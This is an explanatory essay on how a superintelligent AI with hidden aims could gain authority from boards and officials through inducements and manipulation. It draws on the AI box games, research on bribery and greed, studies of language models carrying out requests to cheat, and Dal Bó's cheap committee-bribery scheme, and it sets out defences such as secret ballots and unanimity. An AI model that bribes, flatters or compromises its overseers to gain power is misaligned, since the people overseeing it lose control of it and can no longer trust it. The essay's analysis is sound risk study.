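# How a superintelligent system could manipulate human decision-makers through greed and the limits of human judgement

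## What is the threat, and where does the idea come from?

An AI system with aims of its own could try to gain power by breaking into computers, by building machines, or by getting people in authority to hand over some of their power. Writers on AI risk have discussed the last route since at least 2002, chiefly in connection with superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning and social skill. A decision-maker here is any person or body whose choice carries authority, such as an official, an executive, a board or a safety reviewer. Decision-makers want things that a very able system could supply, and they cannot check most of what it would tell them.

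Suppose the seven-member board of a shipping company must decide whether to let its AI system sign contracts and move money without a human signature. The system already forecasts demand and drafts contracts, and it wrote the briefing paper for the meeting. The board votes yes, four to three. Each yes vote was pivotal, meaning that the motion would have failed if that director had voted no. What led one of those directors to vote yes?

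Perhaps the paper set out the savings, the costs and the system's past errors, and she found the case good. That is ordinary persuasion. In a wider sense, persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, fairly or unfairly, which includes most of the darker possibilities too. One of these is deception, which means causing a false belief on purpose. Crude deception relies on outright false statements, fake identities or forged evidence. For example, the paper might have contained a forged audit, which a call to the auditor would expose. Or every figure might have been true but selected to give her a false picture of how often the system fails, which is also deception, though the auditor would find nothing wrong.

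A decision-maker might approve a move she still thinks is unwise because it would double the value of her shares. An inducement is an offer of money, status or advantage that changes what is in someone's interest to do, whatever they believe. Inducements can appeal to need or ordinary self-interest, both of which can be satisfied. Greed is a desire for more that persists even when someone has enough, so there is always something further to offer.

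Manipulation is influence that exploits a weakness in someone's judgement or motives, usually without their noticing. The system would have manipulated this director if it had inferred from years of email that she dreads looking timid, and had worded the options so that saying "no" looked timid. Coercion is blunter and leaves people no acceptable alternative, as a system would do to the board if it ran the payroll and threatened to stop it.

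### Where philosophers draw the lines

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle sorts their accounts into three rough families. In the first, manipulation bypasses or undermines the target's reasoning. In the second, it is trickery that induces a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or some other faulty state of mind, as Iago does to Othello. In the third, it is pressure that stops short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. Each family misses some cases. For example, the trickery account leaves out a teenager who nags for a phone, and the pressure account leaves out misdirection that involves no pressure. A few philosophers have given up on a strict definition and treat manipulation as a cluster of loosely related features.

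Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, the account that fits an AI adviser most closely. They argue that one can influence a choice by changing the options or how the person understands them. A manager who wants her sales team to stay late may point out that summer evenings bring in buyers, or she may offer overtime pay. Susser and colleagues call both persuasion, their word for respectful influence, because she acts openly and the staff can refuse. If she threatens their jobs, she coerces them. In each case, the staff know how she is trying to influence them. Manipulation hides the influence, and it can do so with true statements. For example, Noggle writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that some evidence suggests patients choose an operation more readily when they hear of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality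 rate.

Scholars disagree about whether an open bribe is manipulation. Suppose the system tells the director plainly that a yes vote will make her rich. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, because she understands the offer. If she yields, she yields either to bad reasons or to an incentive so strong that it amounts to coercion. They say the same of friends who parade martinis in front of someone trying not to drink. Claudia Mills reaches a similar conclusion by reserving the word for changes to a person's inner deliberation rather than to the options open to them. Joel Rudinow's 1978 account would count a bribe aimed at greed as manipulation, because he held that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, and that a person can play on another's weakness openly. His example is a wife who openly seduces her husband out of his weekly poker game.

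In the workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill takes a position between these. In one of her invented cases, an adviser tells a president that tough-looking decisions will win him re-election. The president responds with far more self-interest than anyone should bring to starting a war, yet Barnhill thinks the adviser has only informed him. On her view, manipulation makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that typically go against their own interest, or are likely to in the case at hand. Oddly, this implies that the offer to the director was manipulation if the authority she voted for was likely to cost her the company and the money with it, but not if the deal leaves her rich.

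A board needs different remedies for deception and inducement. Fact-checking exposes crude deception but does little against an open inducement, because a director who takes a bribe may believe nothing false. Conflict-of-interest rules cover bribes but not slanted briefings. It is therefore clearer to call an open offer an inducement, and to call it manipulation only if it also exploits a weakness in the recipient.

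Someone can influence a decision without directly changing the decision-maker's mind. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) distinguishes psychological manipulation, which changes a person's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes their circumstances. In an example Noggle takes from Rudinow, a man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to take him in for the night, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith then climbs a water tower. The police, convinced that he is a danger to himself, talk him down and bring him back, and the clinic admits him. Smith manipulated the police by changing what they believed, but he changed only the options open to the admitting officer. Other tactics don't require changing anyone's opinion. A chairperson, for example, can get the result they want by arranging a series of votes in a favourable order. Similarly, a company that has let an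 AI system run its warehouses for years may find it impractical to refuse the system more authority, even though no director thinks better of it than before.

Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Susser and colleagues say it does, and that a manipulator must mean the influence to stay hidden. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a web page and keeps whatever raises sales. It may settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a person used them, though no person chose them. Michael Klenk would count this as manipulation, because he thinks influence is manipulative when its source does not care whether it shows people real reasons. Others say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. This disagreement affects what evidence about present systems can prove. For example, a chatbot that flatters because its training rewarded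 flattery may do harm, but it is not carrying out a plan.

### The argument in steps

The case for taking the threat seriously has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The system has aims that its overseers do not share. If it had none, its influence would be no worse than that of a capable and occasionally mistaken adviser. The closest available test is whether AI systems have tried to pressure or win over people without being told to.
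2. People control what the system needs: money, computing power, access to other systems, permission to act. How profit could make a company or government dependent on an AI system bears on how long that control stays real.
3. These people have exploitable motives and limited means of checking. That depends on why the prospect of gain makes people easier to steer, how true statements can mislead a careful person, and why people fail to notice an adviser with hidden aims.
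4. A more capable system finds these weaknesses more reliably and makes better use of them. Experiments on how persuasive AI systems are today give a starting point, and the dispute over how far persuasion could go beyond the best human persuaders concerns the rest.
5. Authority can therefore pass to the system by consent, through votes and signatures that look entirely proper. Whether it would do so in practice turns on how an outsider can buy a committee's vote for almost nothing, and on what protects decision-makers.

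The conclusion says "can". It carries no probability, and a reader may accept every premise and still expect good safeguards to hold.

The premise about capability is the hardest to specify, because nobody can list the methods that a smarter mind would find. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, compares the problem to chess. Nobody can predict Magnus Carlsen's moves against an amateur, since that would require playing as well as he does, but it is easy to predict that he will win. The website says this reasoning applies only when there is a large and complex space of strategies to search. Chess has such a space, but it is much less clear whether a conversation with a stubborn director does.

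However, the argument doesn't depend on superpersuasion, meaning persuasive ability well beyond that of the best human persuaders. AISafety.info lists several ways to persuade people, and the plainest is to pay them, which takes little eloquence. As a precedent for where the money might come from, the list cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions anonymously through a scheme that never required its inventor to be human.

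### From the AI box to the present

The best-known early version of the idea was a bet. A common proposal at the time was to keep a powerful AI in sealed hardware, a "box", with a single text channel to its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, replied that an AI far more intelligent than humans would talk its keeper into releasing it. People told him they could just keep saying no, so he offered to play the AI himself, over text chat, for at least two hours, and to pay the other player, the "gatekeeper", for holding out. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did the same that July with $20 at stake. Yudkowsky later played three more games against people who offered him stakes of thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the other two.

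After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a protocol. The gatekeeper may resist by logic, by illogic or by flat refusal, but has to keep talking until the time is up. The AI player may lie. If the gatekeeper runs a test on the imaginary AI, the AI player supplies the result, so the gatekeeper has no independent check. The AI player may promise any riches inside the story, but nothing real to the person playing the gatekeeper. There is only one gatekeeper, who may not consult friends or make the AI argue before a committee. The games therefore tested only whether talk could persuade one person, and left out greed for real money and group decisions. Yudkowsky listed committees among the variants that others might try.

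Other players had mixed results. The Alignment Forum's wiki page *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists 26 games by Justin Corwin, who approached his own subjects and set no time limit. He won many of the games but not all. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage describes playing two more games after a win, to find out whether it was due to skill or luck, and losing both. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), Datawitch describes giving in to a housemate after about four hours, having thought it impossible to lose to a person of roughly equal ability.

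Little is known about how any of this happened, because the protocol forbids the players to reveal more than the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and deciding that the same approach would never have worked on them. One of the players in Datawitch's game defended the secrecy by arguing that people would speak differently if they expected publication. But without a transcript, an outsider cannot tell whether a gatekeeper was persuaded, took a side payment, or gave in to make others worry about AI. Commenters on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* raised the last two possibilities, and one who had won as gatekeeper wondered how many such wins go unreported. The Alignment Forum page does list one published log, from a game between two other players.

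Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. A few wins somewhat weaken the claim that nobody could persuade a determined person by text, but they don't establish a success rate, and every gatekeeper knew that saying yes would release nothing dangerous. The boxed setup is also outdated, since developers now routinely connect their models to the internet. People still face the gatekeeper's choice elsewhere, for instance when an employee decides whether to approve a model for release, or a board decides whether to widen what a system may do.

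In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, listed six "superpowers", tasks at which a system might come to excel: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation includes modelling people's psychology as well as rhetoric. Bostrom expected it to help a system recruit human supporters, talk its way out of confinement and influence what states and organisations do. Economic productivity is also relevant because it earns money that can buy influence. Bostrom started from the premise that a fairly small mental advantage gave humans their dominance over other animals. Another explanation is that humans became dominant because they are good at storing and passing on knowledge. If that is correct, intelligence by itself may bring less power than he supposed.

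In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI could get outside help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking. They compare this to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also give the example of ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model that habitually flattered its users. When OpenAI turned it off, partly to bring in a model that flattered a little less, users demanded it back in numbers that surprised researchers at the company. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the model was not trying to raise an army of supporters. The episode supports the premise that human motives can be exploited, since people lobbied a company's decision-makers on behalf of a product that had pleased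 them, but it is not evidence about whether a system would have hidden aims.

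## Why does the prospect of gain make people easier to steer?

A system that can earn money can make offers to people in authority, who may accept them. The director in the shipping-company example might accept shares knowing her vote is a bad one. She might instead come to believe she voted on the merits, which would make her much harder to catch. Psychologists have studied both reactions, mostly in experiments with small sums. Their results suggest that the size of an offer often matters less than whether the person can take it and still feel honest.

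### How psychologists measure greed

Psychologists, too, treat greed as insatiable. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2022), in *The good, bad and ugly of dispositional greed*, apply the word to possessions, influence, status and sex as well as money. Zeelenberg, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling greed and self-interest*, add dissatisfaction with what one already has to the definition. The definition does not include harm to others. When psychologists asked people what they understood by greed, some mentioned immoral behaviour, but too few for it to count as a central feature.

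*Dispositional greed* (Seuntjens, Zeelenberg and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire to measure greed, the Dispositional Greed Scale, and tested it in five studies, the first with 6,092 participants. Respondents rate seven statements, such as "I always want more" and "I can't imagine having too many things," from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), and their score is the average. In a later sample of 1,300 people, the scores roughly followed a bell curve with a mean of 2.49. A decision-maker picked at random will therefore probably be moderately greedy.

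Decision-makers are not a random sample of people. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans cite a survey of about 120,000 Dutch employees in which greed was higher in banking, insurance, real estate and the extractive industries, and lower in education, healthcare and government. These jobs may attract greedy people, make people greedier, or both. Their review also reports that greedy people worked harder and earned more in a laboratory task but were less satisfied with their lives. Such people may well rise to positions of authority and still want more.

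### Do greedy people take more bribes?

Seuntjens, Zeelenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Greedy bastards*, surveyed 3,413 adults in the United States, Belgium and the Netherlands about misdeeds such as cheating in an exam, keeping a found wallet or taking a bribe at work. Some respondents said how often they had done such things, and others said how acceptable they found them. The average correlation between greed and these answers was 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that differences in greed account for about 8% of the differences in people's answers. A briber who knew an official's greed score could therefore predict little about whether she would take the money.

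Questionnaires can mislead here, because people who readily admit to greed may also readily admit to cheating. The researchers had earlier found that the wish to look good explained less than 6% of the variation in greed scores, which makes those scores more trustworthy but not the admissions of cheating. So they also ran a game with real money. They asked 172 first-year students to imagine that the psychology students' association had dropped €200 down a drain and needed a plumber to get it back. Ten firms made offers, the cheapest of which charged the association €20 and paid the student nothing, while the most expensive charged the full €200 and paid the student a €144 bribe. One student, drawn at random, would receive the bribe for real, and the association would receive what was left.

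78.5% of the students took a bribe, and the average bribe was about €70. Each extra point on the greed scale doubled the odds of taking one, but since most students took a bribe anyway, this would raise a typical student's probability only from 78.5% to about 88%. The students also filled in the greed scale after choosing their plumber, so taking a bribe may have led some of them to rate themselves as greedier. For anyone worried about bribery, the high overall rate matters more than the effect of greed, because most of the students who took a bribe did not need to be unusually greedy to do so.

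Other designs produce less corruption. In *Predictors of Bribe-Taking* (Vranka and Bahník, 2018), 200 people, most of them Czech university students, sorted moving objects on a screen by colour. Some objects carried a number, which was the size of a bribe. Participants who sorted one of these by shape instead earned that many points, but usually made a charity lose 200 points. They took only 15.1% of the bribes that would hurt the charity, and 39% never sorted an object wrongly. Larger bribes did tempt people more. The 15.1% is a share of offers, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 78.5%, which is a share of students. Still, the Czech task made the rule and the damage clear every time, and nobody had to play a role. Vranka and Bahník suspect that people in role-playing games act more corruptly than they would in real life, because they expect officials to be corrupt.

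To study why greedy people give in to temptation, Seuntjens and colleagues asked 302 Americans to imagine two situations: keeping $50 from a rich stranger's wallet, and spending the night with an attractive stranger while in a relationship. Greedier people said they would be more likely to give in. How much they wanted the prize explained more of this difference than how much willpower they thought they would need. On this reading, greed strengthens desire without weakening self-control. But the temptations were hypothetical, and the researchers measured greed without changing it, so they could not show that it causes misconduct. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans also describe a study in which greed predicted corruption only when people thought corruption was common.

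### What the prospect of gain does to judgement

When people want something badly, they focus on the reward and overlook everything else. Much of the evidence comes from fraud. For the BBC programme *The Real Hustle*, the conjuror Paul Wilson and his colleagues played hundreds of classic scams on unsuspecting people, then returned the money. Stajano and Wilson (2011) drew seven principles from these cases in *Understanding scam victims*. Their "need and greed" principle is that people become easy to manipulate once a hustler knows what they want. They link it closely to distraction, since victims notice only what they desire.

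In one scam, a glamorous woman lets a barman overhear that her diamond ring is worth $3,500, though she bought it at a market stall for $5. After leaving, she phones the pub in distress to say she has lost it. Her accomplice, posing as a customer, announces that he has found it and asks for a reward. The woman tells the barman she will pay $200, but he tells the accomplice that the reward is $20. After haggling, he hands over $50 of his own money, expecting to make $150. She never calls back. The prospect of profit and the lack of time to think keep the barman from asking what the ring is worth.

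Stajano and Wilson distinguish need from greed. A person who answers a fraudulent email because he cannot pay for surgery is desperate and hopeful, and the same trick works on him. Education is not much protection either. They retell a story from Frank Abagnale, a former fraudster, who in 1999 visited a company racing to fix the millennium bug. The executives were pleased to have found skilled, inexpensive programmers abroad. Abagnale saw that any dishonest programmer could build a secret way into the company's systems. These are observations by experienced people, not controlled experiments. Seuntjens and colleagues suggest that tunnel vision may partly explain why greedy people break rules, but they did not test this.

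Money can also change what people think is true. Technology Networks describes an experiment in which people judged a joke-writing contest and the contestants could bribe them. According to Saccardo, one of the researchers, a judge who receives a bribe before forming an opinion conveniently decides that the inferior entry is the best. In another version, the judges had two minutes with the jokes before they saw any money. They could keep only the winner's bribe, so they still had a financial incentive, yet 81% chose the better joke. A taste test at a market in India gave consistent results. Saccardo thinks people find it harder to excuse their own dishonesty once they have made up their minds. By the same logic, a director who hears about her shares before she reads the briefing paper is easier to steer than one who hears afterwards. She may also be sincere when she says that the shares made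 no difference.

Small concessions can lead to large ones. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives the office telephone directory as the classic first request to a potential spy. The directory is nearly harmless, but handing it over makes it easier to hand over something else, partly because people like to see themselves as consistent. Burkett also describes how Chinese interrogators in the Korean War got American prisoners to write that life in the United States was not perfect, then to expand on the statement and defend it. Some prisoners eventually claimed on film that they had dropped germ bombs.

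The laboratory evidence for this slope is mixed. In Vranka and Bahník's task, sorting one object by shape raised the odds of doing so with the next by about half, and the bribes had a stronger effect as the session went on. But Nils Köbis and colleagues concluded from four bribery studies that people can go straight to severe corruption when a single large opportunity comes along, as the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* reports. A gradual approach may therefore help a briber, but someone who has never taken a small favour may still accept a large bribe. Some psychologists have also wondered whether people who refuse small bribes feel entitled to accept a big one. Vranka and Bahník looked for this effect and did not find it, and neither did *No evidence of moral licensing in a laboratory bribe-taking task*.

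Finally, people who have done something wrong have a reason to keep quiet about it, which Stajano and Wilson call the "dishonesty" principle. The barman can hardly complain to the police without explaining that he was trying to cheat both the woman and the customer. Victims of the "Nigerian" email scam are in a worse position, because they have agreed to help move dirty money out of a country for a share of it. Several went bankrupt and some killed themselves. An employee who infects the company network while looking for free pornography has an incentive to obstruct the investigation, and Stajano and Wilson suggest that companies consider promising discretion and immunity to staff who come forward. A director who had taken an undeclared payment from an AI system would face the same problem. If she later noticed the system doing something alarming, she could not report it without inviting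 questions about herself, even if the system never threatened her.

### Why spy recruiters look beyond money

Intelligence officers have to persuade people to take enormous risks. CIA trainees learn the motives for spying as MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (chiefly blackmail) and ego. In a study Burkett cites of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989, 47% of those active in the first three decades said they did it for money, as did 74% of those exposed in the 1980s. Yet the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, ended its list of advice to recruiters with a warning in capital letters not to try to buy people.

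Burkett thinks MICE explains too little, partly because the money can be too small to account for the risk. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the Americans from 1953, partly to support both a wife and a mistress. He probably earned a few thousand dollars in all, and the Soviets shot him in 1958. Burkett argues that Popov also spied because his American case officer reminded him of an older brother, helped him look competent at work, and shared his anger at how the Soviet state had treated the peasants.

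Aldrich Ames went to the KGB for money, but it got more from him than he had planned to sell by appealing to his fear of being caught. Ames, a CIA officer close to bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 planning a single sale for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's head of counterintelligence there, paid him, then told him that his safety was the KGB's one concern and that it could protect him only if it knew who might inform on him. Ames wrote down the names of almost all the CIA's agents in the Soviet Union.

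Officers who rely on payment can also damage their relationship with a committed agent, who may start to feel like hired help. Burkett quotes an older handbook, which warns that agents often supply unreliable information when officers discipline them by cutting off their funds. Coercion is worse, because coerced agents become resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment. Burkett prefers six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: people return favours, defer to authority, value what is scarce, stick to earlier commitments, go along with people they like, and copy others.

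His evidence is limited because the study of 104 spies covers only those who were caught, relies on the motives they gave, and uses six principles, which makes it easy to explain almost any case afterwards. Still, his practical point is plausible. If he is right, an AI system that could only pay people would have a fairly weak hold on them, but its hold would be much stronger if it could also do them favours, take their side and help keep their secrets.

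### Cheating with a machine's help

Several experiments have tested whether AI can make people more dishonest for money. In most of them, participants roll a die and report the number, and higher numbers earn more. If the roll is private, nobody can catch an individual liar, but honest reports should average 3.5, so a higher average shows that some participants lied.

In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), people who had read advice to lie, written by the early language model GPT-2, reported an average of 4.99, compared with 4.22 for people without advice. Leib, Köbis and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) with 1,817 participants and a somewhat better model, GPT-J, which they trained on advice written by people. Participants read one short text and could then earn up to £3. The average report was 3.98 without advice and 4.59 after the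 model's advice to lie. Advice to be honest had no effect (4.00). Human advice to lie worked as well as the model's (4.58), and participants could not tell the two apart. Telling them that a machine had written the text made no difference.

The advice probably worked as an excuse. People who read advice to lie rated lying as more justifiable than people who read advice to be honest, about 41 versus 28 on a 100-point scale. The effect was modest, and many participants were already lying without any advice. GPT-J is a very weak model by present standards. These experiments therefore reveal little about how persuasive AI can be, but they suggest that it takes little skill to persuade people to do something profitable that already tempts them.

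Besides giving advice, a machine can ease a person's conscience by doing the cheating itself. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues let people hand the reporting task to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number reported. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. A second study of 801 people, in which delegation was optional, gave almost the same results.

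| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what the machine should report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicitly people had to state what they wanted. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has plainly ordered a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a preference and can leave the details to the machine. Part of the drop may come from the design, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. A person who left it near the middle out of indecision counted as a partial cheat. The results held up, however, when the researchers changed the dial's labels and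 when they compared the numbers reported instead.

In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. By their own account, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and in the die-roll task they requested no more cheating from machines than from people. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out roughly 60% to 95%, depending on whether the task was misreporting dice or underdeclaring income for tax. Newer models have since replaced these, and adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message cut compliance sharply. About 74% of the participants also said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

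The machines in these experiments had no aims of their own, but the shipping company's board is in a similar position to the participants. If the directors tell their system to maximise savings, they never have to approve any particular deception, and each good quarter gives them a reason not to ask how the savings came about. A system with hidden aims could benefit from that lack of curiosity without bribing anyone.

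### The wallets that came back

*Civic honesty around the globe*, a 2019 study by Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, found that people were more likely to report a lost wallet to its owner when it held more cash, the opposite of what would happen if they simply followed the money. The researchers handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at public and private institutions in 355 cities across 40 countries. According to the University of Michigan, where Cohn worked, the overall reporting rate was 40% for wallets with no money, 51% for those with a small sum and 72% for those with a large sum. Money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. Neither the general public nor professional economists had predicted this.

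In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Cohn explains that people care more about seeing themselves as honest than about a short-term gain. Keeping a full wallet feels like theft, while keeping an empty one is only careless. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, notes that the person who handed over each wallet had evidently decided not to keep it, and that this example may have prompted honesty. Even so, this experiment is the largest discussed here and the closest to ordinary life, and it is strong evidence against the idea that everyone has a price.

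The wallet findings can be reconciled with the bribery findings. A wallet has a particular owner, who loses more as the finder gains more, and the finder can't describe keeping it as something respectable. The students in the plumber game cheated an association, and they only had to choose one bid over another. *No evidence of moral licensing* makes the related point that people hold back from harming a specific person but weigh the harm less clearly when victims are abstract or distant. In the Czech sorting task, which falls between these cases, the victim was a charity but its loss was visible each time, and most participants turned down most of the bribes.

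The prospect of gain therefore influences people strongly when they can profit without thinking of themselves as corrupt. It helps if the offer arrives before they have formed a view, if someone supplies a justification, if colleagues seem to be doing the same, or if a machine handles the unpleasant details. Gain has little influence when the wrong is obvious and the victim is identifiable, or when people have already reached their own judgement. A greedy temperament also matters, but apparently less than these circumstances. These findings may not hold for very large offers, since no experimenter here offered anyone a fortune or a share of power. With that reservation, the director would be easiest to steer if her shares came through an ordinary bonus scheme, announced before the briefing paper, and any losses fell on people she would never meet. She would be hardest to steer if offered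 cash to approve a plan she had already decided was reckless.

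## How can an outsider buy a committee's vote for almost nothing?

Ernesto Dal Bó proved in *Bribing Voters* (2007) that, under certain conditions, an outsider can get a committee to approve something that every member opposes, keep every promise she made, and pay nobody. This is surprising because she has to win over most of the members, so one would expect a larger committee to cost more to bribe.

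### Three neighbours and a developer

Dal Bó (2000) explained the idea with an example in an early version of the paper. Three neighbours jointly own a green space. A developer offers them a very low price for it and plans to fill it with houses. Suppose each neighbour would be worse off by 100 if the sale went through, and that it needs two of their three votes. Left alone, they would reject it. Before the vote, the developer promises each neighbour 101 if he votes yes and his vote is pivotal, and nothing otherwise. With three voters, a yes is pivotal only when exactly one of the other two also votes yes. Each neighbour therefore faces these results:

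| How the other two vote | He votes no | He votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 0 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | +1 (a bribe of 101, minus the loss of 100) |
| Both yes | −100 | −100 |

If the other two agree with each other, his vote changes nothing. If they split, he gains 1 by voting yes. Voting yes is never worse for him than voting no and is sometimes better, so game theorists call it a weakly dominant strategy. The other two face the same payoffs, so all three vote yes and the sale passes. Because no single vote was pivotal, the developer owes nothing, and the neighbours lose 300 between them.

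A single owner with the same loss of 100 would have been better protected. His decision would always be pivotal, so the developer would have to pay him just over 100, which she would do only if the land was worth more than that to her. With three owners, she would go ahead even if she stood to make only 10, because she has to compensate people only for what they control, and no single owner controls the outcome that harms them all.

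The result holds for committees of any size and for any voting rule short of unanimity, as long as the briber makes her offer to at least one more member than she needs. On the shipping company's seven-member board, that means at least five directors. The four-three vote in that example would have been an expensive accident for such a briber, because all four yes votes were pivotal and she would have owed money for each. The margin is weak evidence of whether anyone tampered with a vote, since the same scheme can produce anything from one vote more than needed to unanimity.

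### How firm is the result?

Three no votes are also an equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only his own vote, since a lone yes earns nothing. Dal Bó considers three no votes less likely, because a neighbour who thinks one of the others might vote yes by mistake does better to vote yes himself. That is a rather weak reason to expect yes votes from people who know and trust each other, when each could gain 1 but lose 100.

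In a later version, Dal Bó (2004) removed the problem by adding a penny for any yes vote, pivotal or not. Voting yes is now better in every row of the table, so three no votes are no longer stable, and the developer gets the land for three pennies in bribes. The neighbours can talk it over and all promise to vote no, but each then gains by breaking his promise.

The developer does not need to know exactly how much each neighbour objects, either. If she knows the most that any of them could lose, she can promise more than that, because she does not expect to pay. They do have to believe that she could pay, so she benefits from looking rich, unlike buyers in ordinary haggling. Dal Bó considers a committee that ignores any set of promises adding up to more than the decision is worth to the briber. Even then, the developer can win the vote for almost nothing if she could afford to buy a majority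 outright, meaning that the decision is worth more to her than the combined losses of two members, here 200.

*Congress vs. the billionaire*, in the Bangor Daily News, retells a similar scheme that the investor Warren Buffett proposed as a joke. Buffett wanted Congress to pass a bill banning "soft money", a loophole for large political donations. He imagined an eccentric billionaire who promises that, if the bill fails, he will give $1 billion to whichever party delivered the most votes for it. Neither party can risk leaving the money to the other, so the bill passes and the billionaire keeps his fortune. Someone with only $1,000 could not do the same, because neither party would believe he could pay.

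Online voting systems can have this weakness too. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes an attack on SchellingCoin, a scheme in which users vote on whether a statement is true and earn a reward for siding with the majority. If the reward is 10, an attacker can promise 11 to everyone who votes for the false answer, payable only if that answer loses. A vote for the false answer then earns 10 if it wins and 11 if it loses, while a vote for the true answer earns 10 or nothing. Everyone therefore votes for the false answer, it wins, and the attacker pays nothing. Buterin adds that Bitcoin-style mining has the same flaw in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough people are altruistic. Dal Bó's result calls for the same caution, because the proof assumes that people care only about the outcome and the money, and that they work out their best move correctly.

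### How a committee can raise its price

Dal Bó also worked out how different rules change the cost of a bribe. The figures below apply his formulas to three members who each lose 100 if the proposal passes.

| Arrangement | Cheapest successful bribe, in total |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, and the briber can see who voted how | almost nothing |
| Same, but each yes vote also costs the member 30 in public standing | about 90 |
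| One person decides alone | just over 100 |
| Majority vote by secret ballot | just over 200 |
| Unanimous vote | just over 300 |

A secret ballot works because the briber cannot tell whose vote was pivotal. She can still promise to pay members if the proposal passes, but she then has to compensate two of them in full. Bribing an open vote would cost her about the same if she could only offer money for a yes vote, whether or not it was decisive. Dal Bó therefore stresses that the scheme depends on rewarding decisive votes differently. Secrecy is easy to lose in a small group, since a three-nil result reveals how everyone voted. *B-Privacy* (2025) examines systems where some voters have more votes than others. Published totals in these systems can also reveal enough about individual choices to make bribes enforceable, and the paper proposes measuring a system's privacy by the smallest bribe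 that would swing its result.

Open voting has an advantage when members answer to someone. Suppose that voting yes loses a member 30 in support from the people who reappoint him, whether or not the proposal passes. The briber then has to pay each member 30 even when his vote doesn't decide the outcome. That is still cheap. A secret ballot would protect this committee better, because the public would blame all the members if a bad proposal passed, and the price would rise to about 260. But if the penalty for voting yes were above 200, the price would be the same with open or secret votes, and open votes would also let the public see which members to remove. Dal Bó concludes that votes should stay secret unless members are under strong individual pressure from well-informed people. This fits common practice, since general elections usually use secret ballots and legislatures usually vote openly.

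Members can also protect themselves with a binding agreement. If each neighbour had to pay 50 to every colleague who voted no, the cheapest bribe would rise from almost nothing to about 300. But the neighbours would need enough money and a way to enforce the deal. Dal Bó suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose, because they can punish members who vote against the party.

Requiring unanimity solves the problem because every yes vote becomes pivotal, but it also lets any one member block good proposals. A compromise is to let the committee vote secretly, after the briber has made her offers, on whether to switch to unanimity. This ends free bribery, but how much it raises the price depends on how many members must agree to the switch. If all three must agree, the briber can pay one of them about 100 to refuse. If two must agree, she has to spend about 200. If any member can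 demand the switch, the price reaches 300, but every member then has a veto in practice.

### Why paying more people can cost less

A promise that depends on how everybody else votes is hard to explain to a nervous director. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies a briber who can offer only a fixed sum for a yes vote and does not know how much each member objects. The main example again has three members, and two votes are enough. Each member's loss is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only he knows it. The briber wants to be certain of winning, even if the members settle on the equilibrium that is worst for her.

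Suppose the outsider offers money to two members. If one is sure to accept, the other knows his vote will decide the matter. His loss could be close to 1, so she must offer him 1 to be certain of his vote. She must offer the first member 1 for the same reason, so she pays 2 in total.

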